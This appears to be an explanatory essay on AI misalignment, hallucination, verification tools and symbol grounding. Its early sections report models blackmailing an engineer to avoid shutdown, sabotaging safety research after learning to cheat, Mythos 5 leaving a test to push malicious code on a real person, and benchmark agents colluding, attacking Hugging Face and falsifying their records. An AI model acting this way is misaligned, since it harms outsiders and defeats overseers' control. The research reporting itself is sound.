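Training a model to behave a certain way in one kind of task sometimes changes its behaviour in others. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

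*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not produce it, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second comparison is more revealing because the assistant wrote insecure code in both cases and only the reason differed. Someone who hides security holes in a stranger's software is likely to be malicious in other ways, unlike someone who writes them for a class. The best explanation is that training strengthened whatever kind of character would produce the examples, and the model then answered the other questions in that character.

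Training on data other than code can also make a model misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spread to some questions much more than others, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which ones. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong examples of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The spread therefore does not seem to be an accident of one schedule.

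These experiments all used deliberately bad examples, which a developer could leave out. A study by Anthropic instead used coding tasks from Claude's training. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on such tasks. When the model learned to cheat, its scores worsened sharply on every test of misalignment. For example, it sabotaged safety research, although the researchers had not trained it to do so. The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, much as it had when Betley and colleagues presented insecure code as teaching material.

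Examples of good behaviour are ambiguous in the same way. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read different documents about the values they were supposed to have, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models ended up with different values. A demonstration shows a model what to do but not why, and a model that learns the wrong reason may behave well in every situation that resembles its training and badly elsewhere.

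### Teaching the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and found that they sometimes chose to do serious harm. In one, some models blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause and compares several remedies.

They concluded that Claude's safety training had been too narrow. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations, while the dilemmas involved an agent that read emails and used tools. Outside the situations it had trained on, Claude seemed to fall back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, including from a lot of science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name, which fits this account because the scenario then read less like one about Claude and more like the opening of a story.

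Kutasov and colleagues also argue that rewards elsewhere in training had not encouraged the misbehaviour, partly because further reinforcement learning made the models behave better. But the reinforcement learning in that experiment used tasks that targeted harmlessness, so the improvement is weak evidence of how rewards for finishing difficult work affect behaviour.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

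| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Refusing temptation in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | Close to zero |

The second row is surprising because the model improved by only seven points after seeing about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing a temptation very like those in the test. Adding the reasons for refusing improved it much more. Training on conversations in which an AI advised users worked as well as the largest set of imitation dilemmas, with less than a twentieth of the text. The AI in those conversations faced no dilemma and took no action.

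Claude produced the advice by writing a first answer and then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas was 19%, barely lower than with no further training, so the subject of the advice was not enough by itself to reduce misbehaviour much.

The two training methods differed more in separate audits, which looked for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on advice reduced misbehaviour in these audits and produced the best overall result among the models compared, while training on imitations of the test did not reduce it. Developers who train on something close to their own test can therefore make a model look safe without making it much safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained on imitation dilemmas and almost never committed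 blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Documents about the constitution also helped, particularly when Kutasov and colleagues added fictional stories about admirable AI systems. In one experiment, the documents and stories together cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Even giving the model unneeded tools during ordinary safety conversations slightly improved its later behaviour as an agent.

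These results come mostly from two older, smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that such teaching would stop a model from learning to cheat where the rewards encourage it. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied the methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and it very probably also applied them to Claude Mythos 5, released in June.

### An attack on a real person

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking skills, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The model being tested, Mythos 5, had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. The model left the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test, creating fake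 accounts to press that person to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the project's owner as a simulated character, so it may have made an honest mistake about where the exercise ended. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the task from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers removed misleading terms from that summary and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the owner was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was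 real.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and fell outside the task. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. It did not usually stop until the researchers added a section that told it outright not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the owner was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

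Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 plainly invalid reasons that models gave for treating the owner as simulated. Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes argued that the owner could not be a stranger, because a responsible exercise would never involve attacking one. All 15 reasons supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish the task. They had no access to the details of Anthropic's training, so this remains a hypothesis.

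To see how common such behaviour is, they built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four tried in at most 1%. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not try, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task.

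Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, with rates of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Their written reasoning also mentioned a possible alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. They may have become better behaved or better at recognising tests, and these experiments can't show which. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem, because its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently on a network it took to be real.

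### Agents that wanted to understand the scorer

A few weeks before AISI's incident, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a given weakness in a piece of software and bring back a secret string as proof. Nobody had noticed that some of the weaknesses could not be exploited. The agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

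METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had little need to steal the answers, because within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how the benchmark generated its secret strings. They did not submit the strings because they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject any string obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed.

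The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Some risked their own scores by running experiments to gather information for the other agents. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of what they had done. METR's investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read so much material, and they warn that the AI was often unreliable.

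A passing score could not have benefited any of these agents, since an evaluation doesn't change a model's parameters. They most likely pursued the score because earlier training had rewarded passing. The impossible tasks also fit reward hacking, because when honest work can't succeed, an agent that seeks a pass can get one only by cheating.

### How far cheating resembles guessing

Grading that rewards guesses, a likely cause of hallucination, has the same basic fault. A lucky guess scores the same as a real answer, just as a rewritten test scores the same as a real repair, so the model learns to produce whatever scores well. Pretraining also contributes to both problems. A base model that invents a plausible birthday may also complete a scenario about a threatened AI with a plausible plot.

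Guessing and rewriting tests need different remedies, however. A scorer that rewards guessing usually has the right answers and can identify every wrong guess, so developers need only increase the penalty for wrong guesses. When a model has rewritten the tests, the scorer doesn't detect the change, and a larger penalty has no effect until somebody finds a way to detect it.

Results for OpenAI models suggest that a developer could eliminate most of a model's guessing without reducing its cheating. GPT-6 Astra guesses much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on factual questions, but it attempted attacks on outsiders more often in the AISI exercises, in 32% of runs compared with 7%. The comparison covers only two models, and GPT-6 Astra's suspicion that the exercises were fake makes its 32% hard to interpret.

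### Whether misaligned aims limit intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 for what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and on that definition the thesis is hard to deny. For example, a chess program can play just as well without being designed to promote human welfare. If the thesis is right, misalignment limits how safely people can use a system but not how intelligent it can be.

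Some philosophers object that a sufficiently rational agent would discover moral truths and feel bound by them. Bostrom replies that an agent could be excellent at planning without being moved by such truths, even if they exist. His thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not predict which aims training will produce.

The attack on Hugging Face fits Bostrom's view. Hundreds of agents assigned one another parts of a research programme and reached results that none could have reached alone. The same coordination would have counted as a striking success if it had served a goal that OpenAI had chosen.

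The opposing view is that general intelligence includes applying what one knows in unfamiliar circumstances, so a model that can state a norm in conversation but ignores it during a long task has failed to generalise. Hu and colleagues found a similar failure in models that knew the relevant facts about Fermi and Einstein but still named the wrong physicist. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues also support this view, because teaching reasons carried over to new situations better than teaching examples, as it does in arithmetic.

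The two views make different predictions about Mythos 5. If it had merely failed to connect a norm with its situation, evidence that the target was a real person should have helped, and its mistakes should not all have favoured the attack. The evidence didn't help, and its invalid reasons all favoured the attack. That looks more like a strong aim overriding a known norm. But a plain instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays, so the aim did not override everything. The models in these replays also did not always weigh the aim against the norm. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacks included any written reasoning about real harm. In the rest, the models attacked without raising the question, which is closer to a failure to apply what they knew.

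Both failures seem to occur, and even the kind that Bostrom's thesis covers can make a model less capable. The model that learned to cheat in the program-repair example stopped practising repair. A model that believes whatever helps it to finish will make mistakes about the world, and a research agent with that habit would confirm its own hypotheses too often. Neither problem limits how intelligent a model can become, because training can still reward honest work and sound conclusions wherever a scorer can recognise them. The loss of ability should be greatest in work that nobody can score reliably.

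## What search, code execution and proof checkers correct

Developers who can't stop a model from making errors may still be able to catch them before they do harm. They can ground an answer in a source that supports it, usually a web page that the model found by searching, or they can test whether an output is correct with an external check, such as running code or using a proof checker. Neither method changes the model, and they differ greatly in reliability. Good proof checkers almost never accept a false proof, while models with a search engine still misreport many of the pages they cite.

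### How retrieval works

Suppose a nurse asks a model what dose of a drug a national guideline recommends for children. The model first writes a search query, though it may skip this step and answer from memory, or leave out the word "children". A search engine then ranks pages against the query. Many engines do this by converting the query and every stored passage into embeddings, long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and returning the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. An outdated edition of the guideline means almost the same as the current one, so it may rank first.

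The harness adds the top passages to the prompt. Space is limited, so the model may see only a short extract and miss the children's dose, which is in a table further down or in a PDF that the harness can't open. The model is much more likely to give a dose that appears in the prompt, but its parameters still influence every token, so it may instead give the adult dose that is common in the training text. It then generates a citation in the same way as the rest of the text, and nothing in the process confirms that the page supports the sentence. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may guess, because most training and testing still rewards guessing.

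### HalluHard

Search nearly eliminates wrong answers to short questions with one fixed answer. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, and that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are probably faulty. They built a harder test with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published by 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. A second model asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns. The prompts include an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

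A third model acts as judge. It splits the answers into single claims, looks for the cited source and reads the full text, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, an answer might cite the SimpleQA paper correctly but describe the benchmark as covering time-sensitive facts, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so for those the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and a single one counts against the whole answer.

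Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with them on 97% of verdicts about whether the source was genuine and on 88% of verdicts about whether it supported the claim. The rates below may be inaccurate because of the 12% disagreement about support, though the students also disagreed with each other on 7.5% of those verdicts.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
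|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate of Opus 4.5 and cut that of GPT-5.2-thinking by more than a quarter. With search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2-thinking slightly worse in law, but both differences are small enough to be chance. The rates without search are high partly because the test counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, and few doctors could cite a guideline accurately from memory. Both models date from late 2025, so the effect of search is more informative than the rates.

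For research questions, Fan and colleagues report false references and unsupported claims separately. Combining those figures with the overall rates shows what happened to every claim.

| Model | False or wrongly described source | Genuine source that does not support the claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
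| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the false references. But nearly half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims still cited a genuine source that didn't support them, about the same share as without search. Among only the claims that cited a genuine source, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49%. A misreported source is harder to catch than an invented one, because the reader has to read it rather than just search for its title.

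The harness is partly at fault, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. Claude cited encyclopaedic pages more often than GPT did, and GPT cited more research papers, which probably explains much of the difference between them. Opus 4.5 may have done better because it chose sources it could open rather than because it read them more carefully.

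More reasoning may reduce hallucination less than better access to sources would. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, then rose to 33.5% at medium effort and fell to 25.7% at high effort. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% throughout. Models that reason more also write longer answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong. In the fields that required citations, the rate also rose over the three turns of conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the false references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell over the three turns, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

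### Obscure things and invented things

Fan and colleagues also gave models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure things and others about invented ones. For artworks and research papers, they worded the questions about real and invented items the same way. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to make up details about the real items than about the invented ones, for which they more often said they didn't know.

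A likely explanation is that an obscure paper has left a few traces in the training text, enough to make its title familiar and prompt a guess, while an invented one has left none. If so, it is easier for a model to abstain on questions about things that never happened, such as Napoleon's South African campaign, than on questions about obscure papers. A model may also fail to search for a paper because its title is familiar. Reasoning sometimes helped. GPT-5.2-thinking abstained much more often than GPT-5.2 on obscure items, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern.

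### Running code and passing tests

Code execution prevents mistakes in carrying out a method but not in choosing one. A model that can run code doesn't have to carry out long procedures token by token. It can write a short program that correctly counts the letters in a word or prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. But in the problem about Oliver's kiwis, a model that wrongly subtracts the five small ones will put the subtraction into its program, and the answer will still be wrong.

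Tests catch some of those mistakes by comparing a program's output with what somebody has said it should be. How much a check adds depends on how seldom it accepts a wrong answer. If a share p of a model's attempts are right, and the check accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Harder problems need stricter checks because fewer of the model's attempts are right. Suppose only one attempt in 1,000 is right. If the check accepts 1% of wrong answers, only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 0.01% of wrong answers, about 91% are. If it never accepts a wrong answer, every accepted answer is right, and the model's unreliability only adds the time needed to make about 1,000 attempts.

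Ordinary tests are not very strict, because they try only some of the possible inputs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex security flaws in real software. Few of the repairs closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the software behaved. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added code that satisfied the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Passing the tests was therefore weak evidence of a real repair, though the models may do better on routine flaws than on the difficult ones chosen for this study.

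### A proof too long to read

A proof checker tests every step of an argument instead of a sample of cases. The best known, Lean, dates from 2013. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects any that doesn't follow, however persuasive it looks. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians otherwise check their work repeatedly by hand, and how a tiny error can still invalidate a proof that seemed complete.

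The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

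People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released one that he had found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started in an easier setting and steered the work towards a setting that might let him combine two ideas, and Claude contributed a key suggestion near the end. He released a four-page note but no paper, along with 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break.

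The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), people first had to make sure that the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis, which no checker can decide. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Because that statement existed before the proof, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

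Dozens of people then compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and several checkers written in different programming languages confirmed the steps. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because a Lean file can assume anything as an axiom, including the conclusion. One independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

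Proof checkers are programs too, so they can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that a model told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead of finding a valid proof. That would be pure reward hacking, though Breitner has not seen a model try it without being told to. He wrote con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. This guarantee depends on standard set theory being sound, which nearly all mathematicians assume. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy that contained no executable code, in case the original files held anything malicious.

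Readers can therefore trust the result without having to trust Claude. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which Claude took 11 days to turn the known proof into 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each theorem had independently had a 0.1% chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that all were sound would have been less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects a faulty theorem at once, so the model can repair it before building on it.

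The checker doesn't help a model find a proof that is beyond its ability. In August, Claude failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but the attempt produced a smaller new result about the zeta function, which Anthropic also had checked in Lean. A checker doesn't explain a proof either. It established that the Riemann hypothesis was true before anyone outside the project could explain why.

### Proofs about ordinary software

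The same method works on everyday programs. Developers often test a software library by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find crashes but can't prove that there are none. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which researchers converted existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into statements that a checker could verify, and Claude then proved them.

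Each test checks that the program survives the inputs someone has tried. The new statements extend this to every input smaller than 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all is impossible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project covered 239 tests in a few weeks. Formal verification has historically taken experts years.

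Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a checker similar to Lean, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them security flaws. One bug in libexpat allowed certain inputs to make the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them. These bugs are good evidence that the proofs gave developers new information.

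The guarantee covers only the parts of these libraries that the fuzz tests reach. It applies to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, with one task at a time and a fixed amount of memory. A library that decoded every photograph in the wrong colours could still pass, because it wouldn't crash.

A stronger guarantee requires a fuller description of what the software should do. zlib, a widely used compression method, has such a description in a published standard, and OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the version in the Linux kernel follows it. Most software has no such standard, and it is easy to make mistakes when writing one. For example, a programmer might require a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, but a program that always returned an empty list would meet that requirement.

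Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts. But Keles (2026), who is enthusiastic about the technology, likewise warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can have bugs and that people mean very different things by the phrase.

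### Questions without a cheap check

Some software faults break rules that nobody has written down. A bank's website that lets one customer read another's statements may run without errors and pass every crash test. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of using language models to look for them and reports that the simplest worked best. These methods are useful, but a model's judgment that something is a bug is fallible, unlike a crash or a failed proof.

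Much professional work is like this. A checker could confirm that a legal argument follows from its premises if someone wrote both in formal language, but legal disputes are usually about whether the premises describe the case. A historian can look up a date but not whether an explanation of a war is right. Using a second model as a judge helps, and the HalluHard judge was much cheaper than human judges, but it disagreed with them on about one claim in eight, even on the fairly simple question of whether a source supports a claim. By the formula for accepted answers, a judge with that error rate is tolerable when most of a model's answers are right but nearly useless when few are.

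Retrieval removes most invented references and fills many of the gaps in knowledge that cause hallucination, provided that a good source exists and the model can open it. It does far less to prevent the model from misreading that source. Proof checkers nearly eliminate false results in mathematics, and in software they do the same for properties that someone has stated exactly. The remaining failure in both fields is that the model finds no answer, which is much less harmful than accepting a wrong one. Elsewhere, most reasoning errors stay in the output until a person notices them.

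### Whether needing tools makes a system less general

Hendrycks and colleagues would discount what a model does with a search engine, while Burnell and colleagues would test the model and its tools together. Comparison with people partly supports the second approach, since we don't consider engineers less capable for using calculators. Unaided human reasoning isn't reliable over long proofs either. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify.

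How much a model's success with a tool shows about its own ability depends on what the tool contributes. Lean shows where a proof fails but supplies few of the ideas, so a model that proves a new theorem with Lean's help has most of the mathematical ability itself. A search engine often supplies the answer, so a model that does well on SimpleQA with search has shown that it can look things up, which is valuable in most jobs but is a different ability from remembering. The difference matters for definitions of AGI based on the human mind but hardly matters for economic ones.

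A better reason to call such a system less general is that people often have to set up the check. Experts wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and programmers wrote the fuzz tests. In a new field, a researcher has to work out what counts as a mistake before anything can detect one.

People also work without a formal check most of the time. They notice that something looks wrong, or that they don't know enough to answer, and then look it up or ask. By that standard, a model is less general than a person if it fails to notice when it needs a reference book, but not merely because it needs one. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, models noticed this need less often when a paper was obscure than when it didn't exist.

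## Whether understanding requires perception and action

A model that looks up a drug dose bases its answer on a document, but the document is also made of words. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a system with access only to words can't understand them, however much it reads. In their view, understanding requires grounding, in which perception and action connect words to the things they refer to. If they are right, hallucination and brittle reasoning may result from the lack of this connection, and search engines and proof checkers reduce the errors without fixing their cause.

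### The dictionary and the octopus

The classic statement of this view is Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, from 1990. Stevan Harnad, a psychologist, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one unknown symbol with other unknown symbols. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as codebreakers have done with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. Someone learning a first language this way would go round in circles forever. The argument runs as follows:

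1. A purely symbolic system handles symbols by their shape alone, so it can connect a symbol only to other symbols.
2. Connections among symbols don't give any of them a meaning for the system itself. The people who read its output supply the meaning.
3. So the system's symbols have no meaning of their own unless something other than symbols connects some of them to the world.

Harnad proposed that the senses connect words to things. Internal copies of what the eye receives let a system tell one horse from another. Learned feature detectors pick out what horses have in common, and the word "horse" names the resulting category. Words grounded this way can then be used to define others, so a person who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

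Harnad was writing about programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks might learn the feature detectors. A language model is a neural network, but if it trains only on text, its internal numbers reflect only how words relate to other words. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied similar reasoning to such models. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on neighbouring islands exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Small talk goes well, but when the islander asks how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a coconut is. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

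1. A model trained only on text receives nothing but form, meaning the words and their patterns.
2. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as an object or a speaker's intention.
3. Nobody can learn that relation from form alone.
4. So a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

The catapult example has held up poorly as a prediction. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, points out that language models often gave plausible answers to similar questions. A defender can reply that the answers mean nothing to the model, but an argument compatible with any behaviour no longer predicts which tasks a model will fail. Opinion was already divided before ChatGPT became popular. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed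 that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Replies to the octopus argument

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny the second premise, that meaning is a relation to something outside language. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though neither picks out an object. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on the stamps anyone has seen. People would recognise a stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, by its role as something people pay for to get a letter delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts, and text carries a lot of evidence about those relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", including what one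 looks like, and that perception and agency may lead to the richest understanding in machines.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) dispute the first premise, that text is nothing but form, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. Their example is Luke, a student who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it in a message, he says something false about Peano, although the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same words in sand would not be saying anything about anyone. Luke differs from the ants because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself, and a language model picked it up from the same people.

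Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses them, not on whether it has senses. They don't claim to have proved that models' words do refer. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do, and that models have no such intentions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats whether models have such intentions as an open question that experiments could help answer. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their conclusion is narrow, because the octopus's word "coconut" would refer to coconuts even though the octopus couldn't find one on a beach.

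Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that meaning needs a link to the world but deny the third premise, that text can't provide it. They set two conditions for this link. First, an internal state of the model must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. The link may be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Second, training must have selected that state because it carries the information. Post-training that rewards factually correct answers selects states in this way, because whether an answer is correct depends on the world.

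The second condition is the weaker part of their case, because post-training also rewards answers that merely please the rater. However, they don't need the training to succeed every time, since a state whose function is to track the truth can fail and misrepresent the world. On their account, a hallucinated birthday for Adam Kalai is a false claim about Kalai, just as Luke's message is a false claim about Peano. Invented facts are therefore poor evidence that a model's words are meaningless, because meaningless words couldn't be false.

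Coelho Mollo and Millière also reject Harnad's solution. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a network trained to predict the recordings of millions of people. The network would have far richer data than a language model, but it too would have only records that people produced. They argue that sensory data still need something to tie them to the world, and that perception is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they stress that a system's internal state can represent something even if the system has no mind and does not understand language.

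### A board inside an Othello model

Experiments can test part of the third premise by checking whether a network that receives only sequences of symbols learns about what produced them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing discs, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A player therefore has to know the colour of the discs all over the board to tell which moves are legal.

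Li and colleagues trained a small GPT network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only the names of squares, such as C4, not the board or the rules. The move it ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the test games was only 0.02%.

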